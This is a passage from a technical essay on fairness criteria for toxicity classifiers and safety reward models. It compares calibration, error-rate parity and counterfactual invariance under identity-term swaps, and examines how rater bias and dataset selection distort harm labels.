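Can protection from attacks compensate a group for penalties on harmless speech? Hellman discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to add up an algorithm's harms and benefits for a racial minority as a whole, including possible crime victims, but she rejects it as a test of fairness. In her example, an exam wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades. Men who never took the exam may benefit from less competition for jobs, but this does not make it fair to the men who took it.

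Hellman's reply is convincing for defendants and students. It is weaker for a safety reward model because the model scores a language model's drafts, and a draft has no claim to fair treatment. The people affected are those who ask the questions, read the answers or belong to the groups mentioned, and one person may be in all three positions. A Muslim user can be harmed by an evasive answer about Islam and by an answer that insults Muslims. Huq's broader sum therefore fits this case better, but it requires a judgment that equal error rates don't determine, namely how many missed attacks are as bad as one wrongly penalized answer.

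### Which labels to trust

Like calibration, error-rate parity is only as reliable as the labels. Suppose the scorer gives the 70 mislabelled A texts from the previous section an average of 0.70, and the other 630 harmless A texts an average of 0.10, the same as harmless B texts. An audit that relied on the labels would find an average of 0.10 for harmless texts in both groups, but the true average for harmless A texts is 0.16. Hardt and colleagues warn that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased, and ask developers to examine it closely.

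An auditor can test balance for harmless texts with harmless texts alone, which is an advantage over calibration and full error-rate parity. The auditor can write sentences whose labels are beyond dispute, as Borkan and colleagues did with templates, or find a source that rarely produces harmful text. Reichert and colleagues used 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mentioned an identity, and assumed, optimistically, that politicians would not tweet anything toxic. Obviously harmless texts are also the easiest to score, so this kind of test can miss errors on texts whose labels are disputed.

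Even correct labels would not explain why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues construct two lending scores that both violate equalized odds and that no test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can tell apart. One uses a borrower's group, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, as evidence about repayment. The other uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment but differs between groups. Similarly, an auditor who sees only that harmless texts about Muslims score higher cannot know whether the word "Muslim" or a topic such as war raises the scores. Hardt and colleagues present their criterion as a way to find possible problems, not as proof of fairness or unfairness.

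### Equality by making the scorer worse

The filter could also reach parity without helping group A. Suppose it keeps the old threshold for A texts and randomly flags 6.5% of the B texts it would otherwise pass. It now flags 77 harmless B texts instead of 20, so the false positive rate is 8.6% in both groups. The false negative rates are nearly equal too, at 20% for A and 19% for B. But the filter flags 57 more harmless texts, and its decisions on A texts don't change.

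Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness measures are especially likely to stop being good measures once an algorithm optimizes for them, and that enforcing one can harm the people it was meant to protect.

One of Reichert and colleagues' experiments had a similar result, although they had not imposed equal rates. They retrained a neural network on 200,000 comments, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments that did and did not mention an identity. The false positive rate rose from 4% to 24% for comments that mentioned an identity and from 2% to 20% for the others. The ratio between the rates fell from 2 to 1.2, which looks like progress towards parity, but harmless comments of both kinds fared far worse. (The retrained network did miss fewer toxic comments.)

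Hardt and colleagues answer that the decision maker bears the loss from worse predictions and so has a reason to improve them. This works for a lender who loses profit, but a developer who trains a chatbot might not notice the loss, or might not mind if the chatbot becomes slightly more evasive about everyone. A better answer is to drop strict equality. Weerts and colleagues mention maximin, the principle of making the worst-off group as well off as possible. A developer could follow it by minimizing the highest group average score for harmless texts while limiting missed attacks, so that raising the scores of B texts would achieve nothing.

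### Errors that a group average hides

Balance constrains only averages, so low scores for some harmless texts can offset high scores for others. Suppose 900 harmless texts use "LGBTQ" and have an average score of 0.05, while 100 use "gay" and have an average score of 0.55. Together they average 0.10. If harmless texts about straight people also average 0.10, the scorer is perfectly balanced, even though it treats "gay" as a strong sign of harm.

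Real toxicity scorers can treat related identity words very differently. In Borkan and colleagues' test of TOXICITY@6, harmless sentences containing "gay" nearly always scored as more toxic than other harmless sentences. Those containing "lgbtq" did so only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from an unbiased scorer.

Developers can reply as defenders of calibration do, by requiring balance for each term and each subgroup. To limit the number of comparisons, Choi and colleagues compare every other group with a single anchor group, so 50 identity terms need 49 comparisons instead of 1,225. This gives a looser guarantee than comparing every pair, because two terms that are each within 0.01 of the anchor can differ from each other by up to 0.02.

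Rare terms remain difficult because, in Choi and colleagues' guarantee, the error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size. Halving that error takes four times as many examples from that group.

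## The case for a score that ignores swapped identity terms

A group average can hide a heavy penalty on one word, as when low scores for "LGBTQ" offset high scores for "gay". Counterfactual invariance prevents this because it applies to every text separately. For example, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" must get the same score. Supporters of this criterion argue that if a text changes only in the group it names, and is no more harmful than before, nothing justifies a change in the penalty.

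The test also needs no harm labels, so raters' mistakes cannot distort it the way they can distort an audit of calibration or error rates. A developer cannot blame the gap on base rates either, since the two versions differ only in the identity term.

Such gaps affect the policy directly, because both versions can answer the same prompt. With λ = 10, the baseline scores Garg and colleagues reported would lower a reply's reward by 9.8 points for "Some people are gay" and by 0.2 for "Some people are straight".

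### Changing a person's group

The idea comes from work on decisions about people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, such as race, X is everything else on record about the person, U is the unrecorded background, and Ŷ is the prediction. The subscript A←a′ means that someone sets the attribute to a′ in a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact arises from others. The calculation has three steps:

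1. Infer the person's background from what is on record.
2. Change the attribute in the equations.
3. Work out the new prediction, letting everything that the attribute causes change too.

In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer cannot observe aggressive driving, but aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that race, even without using race as an input. If the relationships are linear, adding race to the model makes it fair, because the model can then discount the part of the preference that race explains. Deleting the identity is therefore not a general remedy. Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is fair if it uses only facts that the attribute does not influence, which is the most straightforward remedy.

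Kusner and colleagues also have an answer to the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. Both criteria compare predictions with a recorded outcome, such as loan default. If group membership affects that outcome, for example because prejudiced employers leave some people without work, they think a fair predictor should instead target the part of the outcome that group membership does not cause. The groups' base rates are equal for that part. The impossibility theorem still holds, but they reject the labels for which it makes the two criteria conflict.

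### Swapping words in a text

Garg and colleagues replaced the causal model with a list of 50 identity terms. They swap one term for another and measure the average change in the toxicity score f, which they call the counterfactual token fairness gap:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all swapped versions x′

They compared three ways of shrinking it. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder before the classifier processes the text. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments, each with the original's label. Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss:

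loss = sum of prediction errors + μ × sum of |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the score on the log-odds scale (so f = σ(g)), x′ is a randomly swapped version of x, and μ is the weight of the penalty.

The classifiers were trained on Wikipedia comments, with 35 of the terms available for swapping. The table gives the gaps on short, non-toxic comments from another forum. Its last two columns show the average difference in error rates between two identity terms in comments where no terms were swapped.

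| | Gap, training terms | Gap, new terms | Difference in false positive rate | Difference in false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, μ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, μ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Blindness and strong logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the training terms, and overall accuracy on the original task hardly changed. On error-rate parity, they halved the differences in false positive rates but increased the differences in false negative rates by more than a third. Only weak logit pairing improved all four columns, and it left half of the original gap. None of the methods did much for terms outside the training list, so a developer who relies on them has to keep the list complete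 as new words come into use.

Two methods can each give a pair of sentences equal scores, but at very different levels. Blindness scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, while strong logit pairing scored both at 0.14. Blindness only partly corrected the first sentence's score and made the second sentence look toxic. This is another case of levelling down, and the criterion of counterfactual invariance does not distinguish it from the result of strong logit pairing.

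### Invariant reward models

Several groups have since tried to build invariance into reward models, usually to stop a policy from exploiting irrelevant features such as length. Few tested invariance to identity, but Kumar and colleagues did, and they reduced the effect of prefixes such as "I am a woman" by augmenting the training data.

The other identity test is in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, whose method penalizes differences in score distributions between groups:

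loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) + μ × Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

P_m is the distribution of rewards for texts in category m, and the sum runs over all pairs of categories. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. It takes a large family of functions, finds the one whose average differs most between the distributions, and squares that difference.

Equal distributions do not guarantee invariance. Suppose a scorer gives praise of group A 0.1 and criticism of group A 0.5, does the reverse for group B, and the data contain equal amounts of each. The two distributions match and the penalty is zero, yet every swap changes the score by 0.4. (Whether counterfactual fairness comes down to a group criterion after all is a matter of dispute, as the title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) indicates.)

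For the discrimination experiment, Wang, Zhao and their co-workers selected 35,567 examples that mention demographic traits from Anthropic's preference data and sorted the traits into 60 categories. They trained a policy on each reward model and asked it yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant. They estimated how strongly each trait influenced the answers. The average influence across all questions fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.058 with the penalty.

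Most of that improvement was in age and gender. On questions that only imply the person's traits, the influence of age fell from 0.261 to 0.036 and that of gender from 0.181 to 0.070, but the influence of race fell only from 0.230 to 0.213. The variant that treats preferred and rejected responses separately raised the influence of gender to 0.264. These figures also measure the policy's decisions about people. The experiment did not test whether the reward model gives a response the same score after a swap, or whether it penalizes harmless mentions of a group less.

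A more direct method is to show the reward model two responses and label them a tie. Training then pushes each response's predicted chance of winning towards 50%, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires equal scores. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces a method called Crome that does this. Crome attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. It also adds pairs in which a language model has made one answer better or worse in a relevant respect, so that the reward model does not learn to ignore relevant differences too. Accuracy on the safety part of a standard benchmark rose by up to 13%. A developer could label identity swaps as ties in the same way, but the paper's examples of irrelevant features are length, formatting and style, so its results do not show how well this would work.

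Two newer methods split the reward model's internal representation of a text into a relevant and an irrelevant part, and compute the reward from the relevant part alone. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests its method for length and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists discrimination among the problems of reward models, but tests its method for sycophancy and for misleading topic words in product reviews. When the link between agreement and correctness changed after training, the second method's lowest accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary reward model and 0.54 for a model with the distribution penalty.

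Ng and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a developer can separate the two parts by comparing several raters, without naming the irrelevant feature. One assumption is that no irrelevant feature influences every rater. If all the raters react badly to the word "gay", the method cannot separate that reaction from a real sign of harm.

Averaging over the swap makes a score invariant without any retraining. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that a public reward model, Skywork, gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described someone white or male. One of their remedies scores each response twice:

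paired reward = ½ × [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

The prompt x′ is x with the demographic words swapped, and τ makes the same swap in the response, including pronouns. For example, "The female patient should schedule a follow-up. She can call tomorrow" becomes "The male patient should schedule a follow-up. He can call tomorrow." The two versions get the same paired reward by construction, as long as a second swap restores the original text. Like blindness, this equalizes scores without making them correct. For example, averaging the baseline toxicity scores of "Some people are gay" (0.98) and "Some people are straight" (0.02) would give both sentences 0.50.

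### When the swap changes the harm

The red car example works because race is not part of what defines a car accident, but the group a text names can be part of what makes the text harmful. Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight". Swapping the group can also make a harmless text harmful, as when "black power" becomes "white power".

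Stereotypes raise the same difficulty. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, point out that a sentence calling Muslims terrorists draws on a stereotype that people do not usually apply to Jews, so swapping the groups changes the sentence's meaning. Persecution is a third case, because a sentence denying a genocide is false and cruel when it names the people who suffered it but may be true when it names a group that suffered none.

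Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) generalize the objection behind these cases in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, arguing that fairness sometimes requires a model to treat groups differently. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model that ignores group differences could score perfectly on 32 of them. Two of their own eight benchmarks require a model to judge which of two statements is more harmful, as a harm scorer must. One pair is the same joke about needing loans to buy food, told about Africans and about Europeans. The correct answer is one of the two groups in half of the questions and "equally harmful" in the other half. An invariant scorer would rate every such pair as equal, so it would get every question in the first half wrong.

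Wang, Phan and colleagues anticipate the objection that a platform should remove both jokes. They answer that relative harm matters because moderators mostly decide how urgently to escalate a post and how much human attention it gets. Relative harm matters at least as much for a reward, which is a number rather than a removal decision. The researchers admit that their ranking of harms rests on values that others may reject. Someone who thinks a false accusation of terrorism is equally bad whoever it targets will see no error in equal scores.

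Garg and colleagues compared the baseline classifier with one trained using strong logit pairing, on toxic comments that contained an identity term. The baseline caught 83 comments that the paired classifier missed, and the paired classifier caught 20 that the baseline missed. One of the researchers judged 27 of the 83 comments to have an asymmetric counterfactual, and none of the 20. Asymmetry therefore accounts for about a third of the new misses. In the rest, the identity term had apparently helped the baseline catch comments that would have been toxic about other groups too.

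Missed attacks are the main drawback of invariance for a safety reward model. Invariance was meant to remove the opposite error, a high score for a harmless mention of an identity term, and on those comments Garg and colleagues' method worked as they had hoped.

### Texts with no clean swap

An auditor can't change a text's dialect by swapping one word or hide it with a placeholder, because dialect shapes the grammar and vocabulary of the whole text. The auditor has to translate the text, and the choice of translation can even reverse the direction of the result, as it did in Mire and colleagues' tests.

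Swapping an identity term also leaves related words unchanged. Garg and colleagues mention "Christians go to church", whose natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple". Changing only the first word gives "Jews go to church", which might score high because it is odd. An audit limited to single words can also miss much of the effect. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), replacing one word lowered Perspective's toxicity scores by 0.08 on average, while rewrites by a language model lowered them by 0.15, even though human annotators had approved both sets of texts.

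Philosophers and social scientists dispute whether it makes sense to speak of changing only someone's race. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made the best-known objection in a 2019 article on racial discrimination. If race is partly made up of social facts, such as where people live and how others treat them, nobody can change it while holding those facts fixed. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu, who objected to the argument for calibration, have made a similar argument about sex in causal models of fairness. The objection applies directly to Kusner and colleagues' definition, which depends on what would have happened to a particular person had that person belonged to a different group.

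Garg and colleagues avoid this problem by changing words rather than people. Their approach works for text that mentions a group, but not for testing how a scorer treats a group's own speech. A person who had grown up in another community would probably raise other topics and phrase them differently, and editing the sentence cannot show which of those differences to keep. It is also hard to change only a person's identity in an image. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compares reward models' scores for pictures that differ mainly in a person's race or gender, and concedes that perfectly controlled counterfactuals do not exist. The models preferred white subjects even for prompts such as "dishonest", so the racial preference did not depend on whether the description was flattering.

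### What an invariant score still allows

An invariant score can still have different averages across groups on natural text. In the running example, suppose a scorer uses only whether a text contains an insult, so swapping A for B never changes the score. Of the 400 texts with insults, 320 are harmful, so every text with an insult scores 0.80. Of the 1,600 without, 80 are harmful, so every text without one scores 0.05. Harmless A texts average 0.114 and harmless B texts 0.067, because insults are more common in the harmless A texts (60 of 700) than in the harmless B texts (20 of 900).

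Ignoring the group narrows the gap from 0.107 for the multicalibrated scorer to 0.048, but it also breaks calibration. Among texts that score 0.05, 8.6% of those about group A are harmful, compared with 2.2% of those about group B. A supporter of invariance can reply that the remaining gap comes from insults, which are a legitimate reason for a higher score. But if many of those insults are friendly uses of reclaimed slurs, the scorer still penalizes a group's way of talking.

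Invariance also requires only that different identities score alike, so a score can satisfy it while penalizing every mention of identity equally. When Garg and colleagues gave the blind classifier only the placeholder that replaces identity terms, the toxicity score was 0.54. Training a policy on such a score would not reward preferring straight characters to gay ones, but it would reward leaving out everyone's identity. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* reports that swapping one religion for another changed Perspective's scores only a little, and conjectures that the classifier may treat all references to religion as similarly toxic. A classifier that did this would do well on a standard swap test.

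A reward model can also favor the response that includes an identity term. Kumar and colleagues' reward model for legal advice scored responses that began with "I am a man" above the same responses without a prefix about 93% of the time. An auditor can catch both problems by also testing deletion of the identity term, wherever the sentence still makes sense without it.

### Requiring invariance only of equivalent pairs

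Few supporters of invariance want "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" to get the same score. Garg and colleagues' formal definition lets the developer choose which swaps count, so the developer can limit the criterion to pairs of equally harmful sentences but still needs a way to pick those pairs.

Garg and colleagues applied the pairing penalty only to comments labelled non-toxic. They reasoned that asymmetric pairs should be rarer there, since a comment that is harmless about one group will usually be harmless about most others. But the penalty still affected toxic comments, where the gap fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the classifier's internal representations of the identity terms nearly identical, so it could barely tell the terms apart in either harmless comments or attacks.

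*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) uses a language model, GPT-2, to choose the swaps. A swapped sentence counts only if GPT-2 assigns it at least as high a probability as the original. GPT-2 gives a sentence about terrorism a higher probability when it names Muslims than when it names most other groups, so the method does not force those versions to score alike. The filter deliberately uses GPT-2's stereotypes in this way. It worked better than pairing non-hateful posts with all their swaps. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of hate speech caught, was 82.0 with the filter, 77.6 with the broader pairing and 78.5 with no pairing. The gap on template sentences fell from 1.16 without pairing to 0.53 with the filter.

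One reason for caution is that the filter depends on which version of a post is in the data. A post calling Muslims terrorists is exempt, but if someone writes the same post about Buddhists, the more probable Muslim version counts as a valid swap and the two must score alike. Another is that invariance spread beyond the chosen pairs here too. In the 2020 experiments on Stormfront, the researchers expected scores to keep differing on stereotyped sentences, but the gap fell from 0.50 to 0.04. They attribute this partly to stereotyped sentences not always being hateful. The 2021 paper counts a smaller gap on such sentences as an improvement.

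People can judge the pairs instead, though this requires labels again. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues themselves chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and likelihood, they agreed with the language model only 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), participants judged which pairs of comments a fair toxicity classifier should treat alike. They considered most of the generated pairs relevant, but there was "substantial disagreement" about which ones require equal treatment, and the paper warns against using its labels directly in high-stakes applications. Demir and colleagues worked with domain experts to write a policy for deciding when demographic information matters to a request, then used it to label about 2,500 pairs of prompts.

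These labels require less judgment from raters than harm labels do. Two raters can disagree about whether a joke is harmful and still agree that changing the nationality in it makes no difference. One judgment about a template such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" also covers dozens of terms. The judgment takes almost no effort for ordinary statements of identity, where the false positives of toxicity classifiers were most blatant. The criterion is also most independent of biased labels there, but those are the cases where harm labels were least in doubt. The judgment is hardest for stereotypes, slurs and historical grievances, where raters' own attitudes towards the groups are most likely to affect it.

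A language model could make the first judgment for each text. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to decide whether group membership should matter before answering a question. On four of Wang, Phan and colleagues' benchmarks, this method produced the best recognition of relevant differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often default to equal treatment as a shortcut, even when they can recognize a relevant difference. But correcting a model's first judgment sometimes made its final answer worse. A scorer built this way could therefore rank two texts wrongly even when given the correct judgment that they differ in harm.

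## Why harm labels and identity are correlated, and which criterion each cause favours

In the running example, 30% of the texts that mention group A are labelled harmful, compared with 10% of those that mention group B. Raters may judge texts that mention group A too harshly, the people who built the dataset may have searched for abuse of group A, or writers may really attack that group more often. The cause affects which criterion to choose, because a scorer that ignores identity satisfies a different one in each case.

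### Whether the text or the label comes first

An ordinary dataset has few counterfactual pairs, so it cannot show directly whether a scorer is invariant. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) therefore derives the patterns an invariant scorer must produce in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

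The text causes the label when a rater reads a post and judges it. Suppose a website has strict raters and many posts about group A, so posts about that group are labelled harmful more often. The posts are no worse than others, and an invariant scorer gives them the same spread of scores, which satisfies demographic parity. Error-rate parity fails because strict raters label even mild posts harmful, so group A posts labelled harmful score lower on average than other posts with that label.

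When people write texts to fit an assigned label, the label causes the text. For example, a safety team might ask for 100 hateful messages and 100 harmless ones, and the writers might pick group A as the target of most of the hateful ones. Texts about group A then score higher on average, so demographic parity fails. But if the hateful messages are equally hateful whichever group they target, an invariant scorer satisfies error-rate parity, because it gives both groups the same distribution of scores among texts with the same label.

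Veitch and colleagues turn each pattern into a training penalty on differences between score distributions, either overall or separately for each label. The wrong penalty can increase the sensitivity it is meant to reduce. In one experiment, models learned to tell whether an Amazon review was about clothing. The product influences what the reviewer writes, so the label comes before the text. Swapping positive adjectives for negative ones should not change the answer, but the demographic parity penalty made the models more sensitive to such swaps. A similar mismatch could explain why one variant of the penalty in *Beyond Reward Hacking* increased the influence of gender, though the experiment did not test this.

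### Three causes and three criteria

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend the analysis to calibration. They divide a text into the content that would stay the same if the identity changed, here called the shared content, and the content that the identity affects. They assume that the correlation between identity and label is "purely spurious", meaning that once the identity and the shared content are known, the rest of the text does not help predict the label. An invariant scorer can use only the shared content.

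Their proof uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A path of arrows between two variables normally makes them correlated, and holding a variable in the middle of the path fixed removes the correlation. But if two arrows on the path point into the same variable, the path creates no correlation unless we select cases by that variable. For example, rudeness and religion may be unrelated in general, but in a dataset that contains only posts that are rude or about religion, every polite post is about religion.

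**Rater error**, which Anthis and Veitch call measurement error, has this graph:

shared content → true harm → label ← identity

Raters respond both to the harm in a text and to the identity, for example when they over-rate the harm in a dialect. Because harm and identity affect the label separately, the content shared across groups is unrelated to identity, and a scorer that is invariant to identity satisfies demographic parity. Suppose 100 texts in each group are truly harmful, and raters wrongly label another 200 A texts harmful. A scorer that is right about every text flags 100 texts in each group. But it misses two thirds of the A texts that raters labelled harmful, and none of the B texts they labelled harmful.

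**Selection on the label** has this graph:

shared content → harm → inclusion in the dataset ← identity

A dataset drawn from forums known for abuse can have this form. Suppose there are 3,000 A texts, 300 of them harmful, and the collector keeps every harmful one but only 700 of the harmless ones, chosen at random. The dataset now links identity to shared content, but only through harm. The harmless A texts it keeps are still typical of harmless A texts, so the scorer's error rates do not change. If those rates were equal across groups before the selection, the scorer still meets error-rate parity.

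**Selection on the text**, or selection on predictors, has this graph:

harm ← shared content → inclusion in the dataset ← identity

Here the collector finds A texts by searching for insults but takes B texts at random. Suppose 55% of texts with an insult are harmful, and 5% of texts without one, whichever group they mention. The search makes insults more common among A texts (500 of 1,000) than B texts (100 of 1,000), but does not change how often texts with insults are harmful. Texts with the same content get the same score and are equally likely to be harmful, so the scorer is calibrated.

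All three examples produce base rates of 30% and 10%. The table shows how an invariant scorer would perform on each dataset, with group A's results before the slash and group B's after it. Under selection on the label, the scorer catches 80% of harmful texts and flags 5% of harmless ones. Under selection on the text, it flags every text with an insult.

| Cause | Texts flagged | Harmful labels missed | Harmful labels among unflagged texts |
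|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error | 10% / 10% | 67% / 0% | 22% / 0% |
| Selection on the label | 27.5% / 12.5% | 20% / 20% | 8% / 2% |
| Selection on the text | 50% / 10% | 8% / 45% | 5% / 5% |

An auditor who compared error rates in the wrong dataset would therefore find a large gap in a scorer that ignores identity completely.

In this theorem, a calibrated score must correspond to the same risk in every group, but it need not equal that risk. The scorer must also use all the shared content that bears on harm, which the insult-only scorer in the previous section did not. Conversely, meeting the matching criterion proves invariance only if no effects cancel exactly. Effects can cancel, as they did for the scorer that preferred praise of one group and criticism of the other.

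Anthis and Veitch also prove that under either kind of selection, the most accurate invariant predictor on the biased data is the most accurate predictor of any kind on unbiased data. Selection on the label needs the extra condition that the overall share of harmful texts is the same in the biased and unbiased data. This guarantee does not hold for rater error. They tested this on US income data with a simulated protected group. After selection on the label, the invariant model was as accurate on unbiased data as a model trained on unbiased data. With labelling errors, the invariant model's accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary model and 86.7% for one trained on correct labels.

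Invariance spreads rater error across groups instead of removing it. In the example with 200 mislabelled A texts, a scorer with access to identity would give harmless A texts an average score of 0.22 and harmless B texts 0. An invariant scorer trained on the same labels would give both 0.11.

### Evidence of rater error

The clearest evidence concerns dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English, the more likely raters were to have labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). The correlation with the "hate speech" label was close to zero (−0.06).

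They then asked new raters to judge 1,351 tweets from this and another collection. Some raters saw only the tweet, some were also told its likely dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, raters said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers without extra information, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race prompt. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from the raters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 review, also concludes that part of the problem lies in annotation.

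The experiment does not show which answers were correct. The researchers themselves acknowledge that raters who know an author's likely race may hold back a negative judgment to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the raters were white, and speakers of the dialect might have answered differently.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports that labels also vary with raters' beliefs. In its first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and completed questionnaires about their views. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call anti-Black posts racist (a correlation of −0.57) and slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist (0.09). A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found similar patterns, and conservatives rated posts in the dialect as somewhat more offensive than liberals did.

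So the same raters can make a scorer too lenient towards attacks on Black people and too harsh on the way some Black people write. The leniency was by far the larger effect. Hiring more Black raters might not fix the harshness, because Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in the dialect, though the first study had only five such posts.

Disagreement is also common when people rate chatbots. For the DICES dataset, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 reliable raters from different backgrounds judge each of 350 conversations. The majority of raters disagreed with an in-house safety expert on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe.

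*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses these ratings together with those of 990 more conversations. Race alone and gender alone had no clear effect, but their combination did: East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe. Severity also affected groups differently. Among Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while among white raters it rose by only 11 points. (There were only ten Indigenous raters.)

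These results show how ratings vary with who the rater is, not with which group the text mentions. Disagreement between raters distorts the comparison between A texts and B texts only if it is greater, or runs in a different direction, for one of the two. Aroyo and colleagues also avoid treating the disagreement as bias, because people with different experiences may sincerely differ about what is unsafe. If they do, the "true harm" in the graph for rater error has no single value. Before checking whether the labels are wrong, the developer has to decide whose judgment the scorer should predict.

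A later study suggests that which rater traits matter depends on the subject. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on chatbot responses to prompts related to gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, while ethnicity and politics had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Raters gave different answers on a five-point scale in about 85% of cases, so even a majority label can hide much disagreement.

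### Labels made by models

Language models, which developers increasingly use as raters, can also introduce rater error. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) even uses them as raters to study how views of safety differ between demographic groups, with prompts from DICES.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tests 19 language models on 20 short messages, each written in both standard American English and African American English with the same content. Eighteen models called the African American English version toxic more often, by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and all 19 called it angry more often, by 15.3 points. Because the content is the same, the gap directly measures the effect of identity on the label. However, the result relies on only 20 pairs and on the assumption that the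 rewriting kept the tone as well as the literal meaning.

Törnberg points out that a check against a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal the problem. If 20 of 200 checked texts are in the dialect, an excess of nine percentage points is only about two texts. The human labels may also contain a similar error. In the experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues, telling raters the dialect lowered the share of "yes" answers by 9.4 points, about the same as the gap between the models' ratings of the two versions.

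Tests that vary only names would not reveal it either. When Törnberg changed only the names in short biographies, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more employable than people with white names. When the text was in African American English, all 19 rated the writer as less employable. A developer who tested only names could conclude that the labels favour Black people.

### Evidence of selection

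Harm is rare in ordinary text, so developers search for harmful examples, and the search can create a correlation between harm labels and identity. The collection of 25,000 tweets began with a search for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech. Raters labelled 77% of the tweets offensive and another 6% hate speech, far higher shares than in a random sample of Twitter.

This looks like selection on the text, but it fits the theorem only if the search terms belong to the shared content, and some do not. A reclaimed slur can be a friendly greeting in African American English and an attack elsewhere. Searching for it would collect many friendly tweets in the dialect and many hostile ones outside it. On its own, this would make tweets in the dialect less harmful than the others in the dataset. Such search terms alone therefore can't easily explain the dialect's positive correlation with the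 "offensive" label.

Preference data have a similar problem. Anthropic built the harmlessness part of its best-known public dataset by asking crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses, without defining harm. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in those prompts than in the helpfulness part, where "old", "young" and "American" were more common. Dixon and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the use of "gay" in toxic comments, but in Anthropic's data the crowdworkers' task helped create the pattern.

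The dataset's labels also don't establish that a response is harmless. Workers chose the less harmful of two responses, and Chehbouni and colleagues judged 43.7% of the chosen responses they examined to be harmful. A developer who treated every chosen response as harmless would introduce labelling errors on top of any effect of selection. The 43.7% figure does not show whether such errors are more common in conversations about Muslims or Jews.

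### Where the theorem stops helping

Real datasets combine these causes. The 25,000 tweets came from a keyword search, and the raters judged them without knowing the dialect. An invariant scorer generally fails all three tests when a dataset has both selection on the text and rater error. The search links identity to content, which rules out demographic parity and error-rate parity, and the raters' bias links identity directly to the label, which rules out calibration. Enforcing any one of the criteria could make the scorer less invariant.

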